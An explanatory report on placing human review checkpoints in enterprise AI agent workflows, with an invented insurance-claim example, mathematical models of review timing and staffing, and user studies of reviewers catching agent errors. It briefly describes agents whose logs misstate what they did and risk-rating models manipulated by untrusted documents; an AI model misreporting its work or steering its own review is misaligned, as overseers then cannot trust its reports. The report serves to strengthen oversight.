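# Human review at intermediate stages of enterprise AI agent workflows, and the reuse of reviewers' corrections

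## How a workflow pauses for review and where a correction can go

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling software tools, such as a document search, a database or a payment system. Companies use agents in office workflows, where work passes through stages in a set order. A run is one case's passage through the workflow. During a run, the agent produces intermediate artifacts that later stages use, such as a summary, a table of extracted facts or a draft recommendation. Some companies pause the run at one or more of these artifacts so that a person can check the work before the next stage begins. The person's correction fixes the current case, and the company can also save it for use in later cases. It is unclear whether either practice makes later work more reliable, because the reviewer may miss the error and the agent may ignore what the company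 has saved. The pause also takes time.

In an invented insurance claim, a household policy starts on 1 March, a pipe bursts on 26 February, and the owner phones the insurer on 4 March. The file holds a claim form, a note of the call and a plumber's report. The agent summarises the file, fills in a table of extracted facts, drafts a recommendation, and produces a letter with a payment. In the table, it enters 4 March, the day the owner phoned, as the date of loss. The recommendation stage compares that date with the start of the policy, finds the loss within the period of cover and recommends payment. The letter stage then sends the letter and the payment. Both stages worked correctly from the date in the table, but that date was wrong, and the insurer has paid for a loss that happened before the policy started.

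### How an early error travels

The same can happen to figures in financial reports. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to turn company filings into written analysis, then planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's output. In their example, a false figure of $71.2 billion for Boeing's cost of goods sold (the true figure is $63.1 billion) becomes an 8.3% increase in the second agent's calculations, then a sentence about supply-chain trouble, then a conclusion that the last agent approves as sound. A GPT-4o model without access to the filings flagged 72.0% of the planted errors after the first stage and 50.9% after the fourth. Detection also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%, for a program that compared each text with the correct values, because later texts often no longer contained the original number in a form that anyone could look up.

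The percentages come from tests with planted errors, older models and automatic checkers, so they are weak evidence of how well a claims handler would do. But the same mechanism is easy to see in the burst pipe example, where someone who reads only the finished letter sees one date, used consistently, and has no reason to open the plumber's report.

A later agent can adopt, revise or reject an error, and which it does depends a good deal on how many agents receive the error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six arrangements of cooperating agents that answered questions requiring facts from several Wikipedia articles. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, and by roughly 2 to 4 points when it reached only one agent. The largest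 of the three models had the highest initial accuracy in every arrangement but still lost 21 to 33 points to a shared error. In the claim, the facts table looks more like the shared case, since both the recommendation and the letter rely on it. A recommendation stage that also read the plumber's report would at least have a chance to reject the 4 March date.

### The pause, step by step

The word "checkpoint" has two meanings here, which causes confusion. In the documentation of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, a checkpoint is a snapshot of the run's state that the program stores as it goes. In *Build human checkpoints into the workflow*, guidance from GitLab, which makes software-development tools, it is a moment when a person shapes or approves the work. Review depends on the human kind, since a workflow can store thousands of snapshots without ever involving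 a person. "Saved state" is a clearer name for the snapshot.

A checkpoint needs a saved state. If the insurer places one after the facts table, the software suspends the run there and writes its state to storage. LangChain's *Interrupts* describes how this works in LangGraph, the company's workflow library. A function call stops the run, a database keeps the state under an identifier, and the surrounding application receives the content for the reviewer to check. The run then waits indefinitely. When an answer arrives under the same identifier, the program passes it in at the point where the run paused.

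When a run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node, the block of code containing the pause, from its beginning. A developer who puts the payment before the pause in the same node could therefore pay the owner twice. Chatterjee and Silverlock's *Cloudflare Workflows is now GA* describes a service that saves the result of every completed step, so a resumed run continues where it left off. With either design, someone has to decide which actions happen before the pause and which happen after it.

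Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an approval gate that can hold a run for months or longer without keeping the agent running. The company's sample code for an expense claim gives the approver seven days, and another example sends a reminder after four hours and turns to a manager after 24. Designers also have to decide what happens when nobody answers. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the guidance that Amazon's cloud business publishes for agent builders, recommends a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the operation. This keeps the insurer from paying a claim by mistake, but an owner with a valid claim waits longer. In mathematical models of checking, this delay is weighed against the errors caught.

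AWS advises builders to show the reviewer the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the relevant data sources and the potential consequences. It warns that a reviewer who gets only the proposed action is performing a formality. It also advises builders to store this material before they notify the reviewer, and to show it in the same interface where the reviewer approves or denies the action. For the burst pipe, a useful screen would show the row "date of loss: 4 March" beside the call note, the plumber's report and the policy's start date. The last agent in Singh and Pawar's chain had no source documents, so it could check only whether the text agreed with itself. A human reviewer without the sources would have the same limitation. It takes experiments to establish whether reviewers find the error when they can see the sources.

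The reviewer can then answer in several ways:

- approve the table, and the run goes on with 4 March in it;
- edit the row to 26 February;
- reject the table, which ends the run or hands the claim to an employee;
- redirect the agent, for instance by telling it to take all dates from the plumber's report and fill in the table again.

The software limits how a reviewer can respond. Cloudflare's sample code lets reviewers approve or reject, while LangGraph can also accept edited content and continue the run with it. Editing matters a great deal for intermediate artifacts, because rejecting a table over one wrong row discards the correct rows too.

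When the workflow resumes, the corrected date has to reach the later stages, and this can fail. In one experiment, Singh and Pawar placed automatic checks between the agents. When a check found a wrong figure, it attached a note with the right one for the next agent to use. In 87 of 266 interventions, about a third, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one did not appear in the text. It is safer to write 26 February into the table itself, so that the recommendation stage has no other date of loss to read. If the reviewer notices the mistake only after the agent has drafted the recommendation, editing the table is not enough, because the draft is still based on the old date. *Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) proposes that the software keep the old judgment, link it to its replacement and work out again whatever depended on it. The design is conceptual, and the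 paper leaves its implementation and testing to future work.

### Where the pause goes and what sets it off

AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals, and GitLab warns that teams learn to bypass checks that are equally burdensome for everything. The research firm Gartner identifies four places to put a checkpoint and five triggers that activate one, according to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia (2026).

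Before taking a consequential action, the agent can present what it intends to do and wait for a person's explicit approval. Each such stop adds waiting time and labour, so Gartner reserves it for cases where a wrong action would do more harm than the delay. The agent can also start a pause itself, called an escalation, when it meets an ambiguity during the run and needs direction. The argument for escalation is that answering a question in the middle of a task takes less work than repairing the finished result. A third option is to hold a finished output for review before it goes to a customer, a system, a record or a later process, which works only if the company can reliably hold the output back. Finally, people can sample finished cases at regular intervals to see whether quality is drifting.

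The triggers settle when a person comes in:

- The model or the system signals uncertainty.
- The matter belongs to a listed category, such as customer complaints, regulated advice, legal questions or sensitive business decisions. These go to a person however confident the agent appears.
- The agent tries to act outside its limits, policies or authority, and the attempt itself is the signal.
- The action exceeds a preset threshold of business impact, such as a large sum, an important account change or a large volume of data.
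- The case falls into a fixed share of completed work that people review regardless of risk.

The burst pipe case may well pass through that list without being stopped. The agent found a real date in the file, and there was no obvious reason to doubt it. The claim is routine, the agent has authority to send letters, and a kitchen repair probably costs less than any payment threshold. Sampling might pick up the case, but only after the money has been paid. A standing checkpoint on the facts table would stop it. This checkpoint fits Gartner's third placement if "a later process" includes the next stage of the same workflow.

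AWS's baseline has a similar gap. It lets read-only operations proceed without review, asks for one reviewer on low-risk changes, and applies stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Reading a file and listing its facts would probably count as read-only, so the first pause would come at the letter and the payment, two stages after the mistake. A reviewer could still find the mistake then if the screen links back to the plumber's report. AWS also says fixed logic should decide which requests need approval, because a language model that reads the same untrusted documents as the agent can be manipulated into giving a low risk rating. This concern bears on the uncertainty trigger, particularly because insurance files consist largely of documents that outsiders supply.

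In its guidance, GitLab recommends placing the main checkpoint even earlier, at the plan. It argues that by the time an agent has written code, the approach and assumptions are already in place, and a review of the result rarely reverses them. In a claims department, the equivalent is for someone to check which document the agent should use for the date of loss before it processes any files. That review could prevent the confusion between the two dates, but often nobody thinks to check for it until a reviewer has corrected it once.

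### What a correction record holds

Correcting a cell in a table fixes one claim. For the correction to be useful later, it needs a record of five things. For the burst pipe, these are the original entry ("date of loss: 4 March"), the edit ("26 February"), the reason (4 March is the day of the phone call, but the loss happened when the pipe burst), the source (the page of the plumber's report that gives the date) and the reviewer (the claims handler's name, with the time of the decision).

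The reason is the most important part of the record. An agent or a colleague who saw only the original and the edit could conclude that the earliest date in a file is the right one, and would then choose the wrong date in the next file that mentions an older leak. The reason also shows which cases the correction applies to. For example, some liability policies are written on a "claims-made" basis, where cover depends on when someone makes the claim, so the reporting date is the one to check against the policy period. The source lets a second person check the correction, since reviewers also make mistakes. The reviewer's name shows who had the authority to decide and whom to ask.

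Ordinary approval software captures some of this. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, when they were notified and responded, the operation, the decision and its rationale. Cloudflare's sample code, if copied unchanged, would record only part of this. An approval includes the approver's name and the time but only a stock reason, "Expense approved", while a rejection includes the reviewer's own reason but no name. Quinto and colleagues would also save a snapshot of what the reviewer could see when deciding. The insurer could then tell whether a handler who approved 4 March had overlooked the plumber's report or never had it on screen.

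*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser page for reviewing the work of agents that people otherwise run from a text terminal. The agent submits a draft email, a plan or a code change and waits while the user edits it directly. When the user changes or deletes something and gives an explicit reason, the system writes the feedback to a file named MEMORY.md, which the agent takes into account in future runs. In one demonstration, the agent drafted an email reply in formal English, and the user asked for a lighter style with emoji. The agent then answered the next email in that style without a new instruction.

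This evidence is slim, because Zhuang and colleagues offer three walkthroughs as illustrations of what the tool can do and did not run a controlled user study. Style is also an easy test, since the user sees at once whether the next email has the right tone but can't tell a wrong date of loss from a right one just by looking at it. A file of one person's preferences can also omit the source and the name, but a department with thirty handlers needs them.

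### Where the correction can go

A memory file is one destination among several. The table follows the invented correction to each of them.

| Destination | What becomes of the corrected date |
|---|---|
| This run only | 26 February replaces 4 March in this claim, and the next claim starts as if nothing had happened. |
| Retrieval source, a document or record that the agent looks up during a run | The corrected case joins a collection that the agent searches when it meets a similar file. |
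| Procedure, the written instructions for a stage | The instructions for extracting facts gain a line: take the date of loss from the account of the incident, never from the call note. |
| Rule, a condition and an action that software applies in the same way every time | If the date of loss equals the reporting date, the software holds the table for review. |
| Template, a fixed form for an artifact | The facts table gets two required date fields, one for the loss and one for the report, each with a page reference. |
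| Tool scope, the tools, data and argument values that the agent may use without asking | The agent may no longer issue a payment by itself when the loss falls close to the start of the policy. |

A correction's effect depends on where it goes. A retrieval source helps only if the agent finds the old case and recognizes that it applies, and a procedure helps only if the agent follows it. The rule fires whenever its condition is met, including on the many honest claims that people report on the day of the accident. A template can require a date in each field but cannot ensure that the date is correct. Narrowing the agent's tool access doesn't make the mistake less likely, but it means a person checks before money is paid. For this last case, GitLab advises deciding beforehand who is told of a failure, how the agent's access is paused and how the limit is tightened before work resumes. A company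 can also retrain the model on the accumulated corrections.

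## Mathematical models of when an intermediate check pays

Each checkpoint takes reviewers' time, so a company has to decide how many to use and where to put them. Elementary probability gives part of the answer, and it supports intermediate checks less strongly than one might expect.

### What a check adds to accuracy

Suppose a workflow has *n* stages and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*. A run is right only if every stage is right, so an unreviewed run is right with probability pⁿ. Now suppose a person reviews the artifact at every stage and recognises a share *d* of the wrong ones, called the catch rate. A stage stays wrong only when the agent makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, which has probability (1−p)(1−d), so the whole run is right with probability (1−(1−p)(1−d))ⁿ. If a person instead reviews only the finished run and catches a share *D* of wrong runs,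 the probability is pⁿ + (1−pⁿ)D.

The insurance claim passes through four stages. If the agent gets each stage right 90% of the time and each reviewer catches 70% of errors (both figures are invented), 65.6% of unreviewed runs are correct. A review after every stage raises that to 88.5%, and a single review at the end raises it to 89.7%.

A single final review does slightly better than four stage reviews. About 29% of runs contain exactly one error, and both arrangements have a 70% chance of catching it. The difference comes from the 5% of runs with two or more errors. Stage reviewers must catch each error separately, so they have a 49% chance of catching both errors in a run with two. Under the formula for the final review, a reviewer who notices any error corrects the whole run. Four reviews do better only if the final catch rate falls below about 67%.

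This comparison assumes that errors at different stages are independent and that each stage reviewer judges only that stage's artifact. It also assumes that all reviewers, including the final one, have the same catch rate, fully repair the errors they catch, and never spoil correct work. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Right after four reviews | Right after one final review |
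|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Catch rate is 72.0% at each stage but 50.9% at the end | 89.3% | 83.1% |
| Only two thirds of the repairs succeed | 80.3% | 81.7% |
| Reviewers spoil 2% of the correct work they see | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Half the files are easy (98% per stage) and half are hard (82%) | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| Stage reviewers also catch 70% of errors left over from earlier stages | 95.9% | 89.7% |

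The catch rates in the second row are GPT-4o's after the first and last stages of Singh and Pawar's chain. That decline is enough to put four reviews six points ahead.

Singh and Pawar also used their automatic checks to compare placements. Without checks, 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the final report. A check after the last agent left 58.4%, and checks after every handoff left 16.2%. The end check could only detect errors, because no later agent was there to receive a correction, whereas a human reviewer at the end can fix a report or send it back. The gap between the two placements therefore reflects the chance to repair as well as the timing. The first check alone flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged 76.9%, so the second and third added only 1.5 percentage points. That is partly because every planted error was in the first agent's output, and a workflow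 that makes new mistakes at later stages would get more from later checks.

Repair is harder than the formulas imply. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to the earliest fault. Returning the agent to its state just before that fault would have been enough to repair 35 of the runs. In another 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. If a reviewer returns the claim to the facts table without telling the agent which date to use, the agent may use 4 March again.

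The same study gives some support to checking early. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A person reading that evidence at a checkpoint might have acted. But Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, so we can't tell from their figures how often agents recover from an early mistake without help.

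Staged review suffers most when reviewers spoil correct work, because each run passes four people who could do so. Singh and Pawar's program wrongly rejected a correct figure in only one of 266 interventions, but it had been given the correct answers, which claims handlers don't have.

The formula pⁿ assumes independence between steps. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to long tasks by assuming a constant failure rate per unit of work, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) disputes this conclusion because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the rate appear to decline even if it is constant within each task. Insurance files are probably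 such a mixture. In the table, this mixture makes little difference to the choice between four reviews and one, but a large difference to which files deserve a review.

The biggest gain in the table is in the last row, where two more reviewers check any wrong date that the second reviewer misses. This gain assumes that reviewers miss errors independently of one another. By the same arithmetic, four independent readings of the finished run would make 99.7% of runs right, which is implausible. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) describes the equivalent problem among agents that vote on an answer. If they share a wrong source, they can all repeat its error, so a large majority may reflect a single mistake. In the same way, four handlers who each rely on the call note would all agree on 4 March.

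Some artifacts are hard to judge before the rest of the work exists. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) builds on research dating to the 1960s that weighs the cost of inspecting production lines against the risk of letting defects through. That approach fails when a component can be tested only after assembly, or when a step in a proof looks odd but is valid in context. A summary of a claim can be similarly hard to judge, because nobody knows which omitted details matter until the recommendation depends on one.

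Emadi's own results concern a different benefit of intermediate checks, which is showing where a process went wrong. In a long process, the final outcome carries very little information about the early stages. For this reason, one worked example, a 50-stage chip process with 10,000 test wafers, needs at least one intermediate check, although a modest change in one parameter removes the need. A four-stage office workflow is short enough that a reviewer can probably trace an error back from the end. Still, a correction made at the facts table already identifies the stage where the error occurred, which a company needs to know if it wants to reuse the correction.

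More reviews are therefore not automatically better. An intermediate review is worthwhile if the error is easier to see or fix at that point, or if the next stage does something irreversible, such as paying the owner. When stages differ in reliability, one well-placed review can also provide most of the improvement that four would. If the agent gets the facts table right only 70% of the time and each other stage 98% of the time, about 66% of unreviewed runs are right, much as before. Reviewing the table alone raises this to 85.6%, and reviewing all four stages raises it to 89.4%.

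*Sherlock* (2025) automates this choice by identifying the most error-prone steps of a workflow and attaching automatic verifiers only to those. When a check fails, the workflow returns to the last verified output. Average accuracy was 18.3% higher than without verification, and verification cost 26.0% less than with a method based on Monte Carlo search. The result supports selective placement, but it doesn't measure what human reviewers would catch, because the verifiers are software.

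### What a check does to time

An early check can save time even when it leaves accuracy unchanged, because the agent has less to redo. For *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Most looked at the result to *confirm* it and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to *diagnose* the first error. They then told the agent how to *correct* it and waited while the agent *redid* the work from that step onwards.

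The model assigns a time to each part of this cycle. Let V(i) be the shortest expected time to finish once the user knows that all steps up to *i* are right. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error in steps i+1 to j) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m−1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*, and V(*i*) is the smallest value of T(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*. The user always spends time on the confirmation. If there are no errors, the run continues from *j*. If the first error was at *m*, the user also spends time finding it, explaining it and waiting for the redo, and then counts only the steps before *m* as settled, since the agent may get *m* wrong again.

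The best schedule of checks can be found with dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and builds on them. There is always a check after the last step, so the programme starts there and works backwards, calculating the best next check from each earlier position. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the programme runs again on the remaining steps.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. They give the best next check as 2 from a start at 1, 3 from a start at 2, and 5 from a start at 3. Solving the recursion produces the same answers if "start" means the next step to run. An error-free run therefore has two checks, one after the two unreliable steps and one at the end. The start at 2 arises when the user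 finds that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, and the next check then follows step 3. The expected time comes to about 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. (These totals leave out the agent's first attempt and the time spent explaining corrections, which are the same under any schedule.)

The team then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. The agent was simulated, with fixed timing and planted errors, so that everyone faced comparable mistakes. Each participant did three kinds of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Each also did one trial without an error. The order of tasks and methods varied, as did the position of the error.

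Intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 seconds (95% confidence interval 253.4 to 276.0) to 228.9 seconds (219.7 to 238.0), a saving of 13.54%. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. The saving varied a good deal between tasks:

| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
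| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% (47.6 seconds) |
| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 7.46% (17.4 seconds) |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% (49.0 seconds) |

The saving varied even more with the position of the error. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The overall saving of 13.54% therefore depends on where the researchers planted the errors. It could be larger if agents in offices tend to go wrong as early as those in Wang and colleagues' failed runs. But the comparison appears to rest entirely on trials with an error, and an extra check only adds time to a run without one.

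Participants in the experiment spent 78% of their time waiting for the agent and 22% confirming and diagnosing. Much of the benefit came from a 22% fall in redo time. Participants had to wait through each redo, but a claims handler can open another file, so the saving in paid working time might be considerably smaller. The gains in confirming and diagnosing should carry over better to the workplace. Diagnosis got 17% faster, and each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to look through.

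The experiment measured speed and gave no result on the accuracy of the finished work. In the survey, 81% of participants agreed that intermediate checks reduced errors, but this was only their impression. The model cannot show whether checks improve accuracy either, because it assumes that a user who checks a result always knows whether it is right.

That assumption fits much office work poorly. Zhou and colleagues limit their model to tasks with a clear difference between correct and incorrect outputs, but even so, their first eight participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. Two of the five were hotel bookings, where the agent had sometimes chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it was hard to say whether that was a mistake. Insurers have the same difficulty when an owner describes a slow leak as sudden. Two experienced handlers may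 disagree about the claim, in which case there is no "first wrong step" to find.

The model also assumes that once a step is approved, everything before it is correct. If a tired handler approves the table with the wrong date, 4 March, in it, a colleague who later notices a problem will start searching at the recommendation, which comes after the mistake. A checkpoint that misses an error can therefore be worse than no checkpoint, because it leads people to search in the wrong place.

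One of the paper's simulations placed checks at random, and total time was long with very few or very many of them. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random policy, which had the same number of checks, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions when steps are alike. In another simulation, a 16-step task needed a check after nearly every step if the agent got at most 70% of steps right. The number of checks needed fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% one check at the end was enough. A schedule may therefore have too many checks once a company moves to a more accurate agent.

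### When reviewers run out of hours

Both calculations so far assume that a reviewer is available whenever a run pauses. A company with 1,000 runs a day and four three-minute reviews per run needs 200 hours of review a day, or 25 people reviewing for eight hours each.

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models cases that arrive at irregular intervals and wait for a team with limited hours. One factor in the average wait is the team's load divided by its spare capacity. In the example, the load is 200 hours a day, so this factor is 25 with 26 reviewers, who have 8 hours to spare, and 5 with 30 reviewers, who have 40. With only 25 reviewers there is no spare capacity, and the queue grows without limit. Missed errors add to the load because some come back to the same team as complaints and repairs. Four reviews still let through 115 wrong runs a day, and if each took an hour to fix, the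 team would need 315 hours a day rather than 200.

Three minutes may also be the wrong length for a review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a review as a search in which the chance of finding an error after V minutes is 1−e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Checking drafts is not worthwhile when their error rate is below κ/(c−R), where *c* is the cost of a missed error and *R* the cost of repairing a caught one, both in minutes. If κ is 5, *c* is 600 and *R* is 10, that threshold is about 0.85%. A 70% catch rate in three minutes implies a κ of about 2.5. With the same costs and an error rate of 10%, the best review would last nearly eight minutes, and the day's reviews would take about 525 hours. Three minutes is the right length only if a missed error costs about 83 minutes more than a caught one, which seems low for a wrongly paid claim.

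Few companies would staff for this, so most will have to leave some work unchecked. The next table compares ways of doing that under the original assumptions. In the third row, the agent escalates a fifth of its artifacts, including 60% of the wrong ones. The 60% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Policy for 1,000 runs | Reviewer hours | Right runs | Wrong runs let through |
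|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 656 | 344 |
| Random fifth of artifacts | 40 | 698 | 302 |
| Escalated fifth, with 60% of the wrong artifacts | 40 | 787 | 213 |
| One final review per run | 50 at 3 minutes, 200 at 12 | 897 | 103 |
| Every artifact | 200 | 885 | 115 |

Escalation saves 160 hours compared with reviewing everything and lets through 98 more wrong runs. For the same 40 hours, random sampling prevents 42 wrong runs and escalation prevents 131. If the escalated fifth contained only a fifth of the errors, escalation would prevent only as many wrong runs as random sampling. This is a real possibility for mistakes like the burst pipe date, which the agent has no reason to doubt. Asking several copies of the agent and escalating when they disagree would not help if they all read the same call note. Selecting files by difficulty offers a better chance. If the company could recognise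 the hard half and review every stage of those files only, it would use 100 hours and get 86.2% of runs right, compared with 78.8% if it reviewed a random half.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to catch errors, but it can show what the escalation rule misses. It can also show when checking has stopped being worthwhile, though only with a large sample. With Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, reviewers would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors before the company could be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was below it.

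A busy team tends to drift towards checking less, whatever the official policy. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer examines a draft only if its apparent risk of error is above a threshold, which rises with the harm done by keeping other cases waiting. In one of their calculations, the best threshold rose from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts became more common, so reviewers let more doubtful work through unexamined, which is the rational response to a long queue.

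The change may also be sudden. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a small change in a worker's or an AI's ability can switch the worker from checking the output to accepting it unchecked. Lijo found that an AI reviewer similarly checked either almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the error rate it had been given. When that rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures, and the share of briefs sent out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. People may not behave this way, but a company that tells its reviewers how good the agent is should make sure the number is right.

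These models all count a review's benefit only in the case reviewed. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) also counts the effect on later cases. Each case has three stages, all of which must be right. The AI initially has a 40% error rate at each stage, and reviewers can initially correct 40% of the errors they see. Without review, 21.6% of cases are right. Reviewing one stage raises the chance that the case is right to 27.4%. A successful correction may also reduce the AI's error rate at that stage to 25%, which would make 27.0% of later cases right without any review. One such lasting correction is therefore worth nearly as much as reviewing that stage in every later case. The model assumes that each successful correction has an 80% chance of producing this improvement, and the value of scarce review time depends heavily on that assumption.

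## Experiments on how well people find errors in an agent's work

The 70% catch rate in the insurance example was invented, and a company needs a measured rate before it can tell which reviews are worth their cost. In the experiment that comes closest to measuring one, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers from an agent. In another, most people trusted a plan that was bound to fail. Most participants judged everyday tasks that someone else had set, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a claims handler would catch errors.

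### Working alongside an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that carries out tasks in a web browser. It logs its steps with summaries and screenshots, and the user can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone.

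In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once so the researchers could see how people check work they have not been watching. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, to list a cooking site's tuna appetisers in a file, and to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

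These counts mix the agent's mistakes with the reviewers' misses, so they don't give a catch rate. The closest evidence comes from six attempts at the aquarium task in which the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three then got the right answer. The formulas for placing checks assume that reviewers fix the errors they see, which did not happen here.

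In the one failed pizza order, the participant relied on the agent's log instead of checking the cart in the browser. The log listed three items as added, but the cart held two. A claims handler would make the same mistake if they trusted the agent's note that it had confirmed the date of loss and didn't open the plumber's report. Other participants saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust the result anyway.

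It was also hard to say what counted as an error. One participant saw that the agent had found five of the six recipes and thought that was probably good enough. The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed disagreed about whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Several people changed their request after seeing some of the results, for instance by adding dishes after seeing the menu. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that people could not always specify a task completely in advance, because some choices came up only while the agent was working.

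Claims handlers disagree about files too, which makes a catch rate harder to define and corrections harder to reuse. An edit may reflect one handler's preference for one file, and a colleague might have left the same entry alone.

### Why a sensible process misleads

The second study had no live agent. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, looked at finished tasks and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers had prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's actions as a sequence of boxes. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification summary listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with each requirement ticked or not. Participants could also open the full log with every kind of summary.

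| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so the best and worst summaries are six judgments apart. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, and the flowchart may have had the harder ones. People spent over two minutes longer per task with the specification than with the others, which could explain at least some of its advantage.

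When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained in writing that the agent's process looked reasonable. They said it had visited a sensible website, followed logical steps, and done roughly what they would have done.

A sequence of steps can show that something is missing, but not that the agent carried out a step badly. In one task the agent had to find reviews by parents, and a participant correctly rejected its answer because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the reviewer had a child. A flowchart of the burst pipe claim would read: open the file, find the date of loss, compare it with the start of the policy, recommend payment. A good handler would follow the same steps, and the flowchart would look the same whether the agent used 4 March or 26 February.

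Some participants also accepted wrong answers because they could see supporting material on the screen for every criterion they could think of, even though they had not opened all of it. The specification, which left out the process, did not solve the problem either. Several people felt lost with it, and they went back to the full log eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations.

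### A better display and its side effect

For the third study, the researchers combined these ideas in a new interface. It put the requirements and assumptions under the log and linked each one to highlighted passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with Magentic-UI's original display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use the browser freely and had about five minutes per task.

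The study reports its results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the ordinary spread of the scores. This makes it possible to compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured on a seven-point scale. The calculation is

g = (average with new display − average with old display) / s × (1 − 3 / (4f − 1))

where *s* is the standard deviation of the two groups combined and *f* is the total number of observations minus two. The last factor shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new display and 270.8 with the old one. The difference is −41.2 seconds and the standard deviation is about 61.7, which gives −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium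 one and 0.8 a large one.

Participants found errors faster by a medium-sized margin, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no time saving. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94), which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not regard as a meaningful gain. The effect on participants' confidence when they missed an error was large, at 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88).

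The counts behind these effects are small enough to list below. Those in the first two rows can be calculated from the study's averages for each group.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Time when missing an error | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
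| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The catch rate was 54% with both the old and new displays. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display. In the insurance example, a 54% catch rate at each of four reviews would make 82.9% of runs correct, compared with 88.5% at the hypothetical 70%.

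The confidence scores may matter more to a company than the time saved. With the old display, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a supervisor could have sent low-confidence approvals for a second look. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The researchers suspect that the ticks beside the requirements caused this. They had based the ticks on the agent's own log, so reviewers saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met. An automated interface that relied on the agent's account of its work could have the same flaw.

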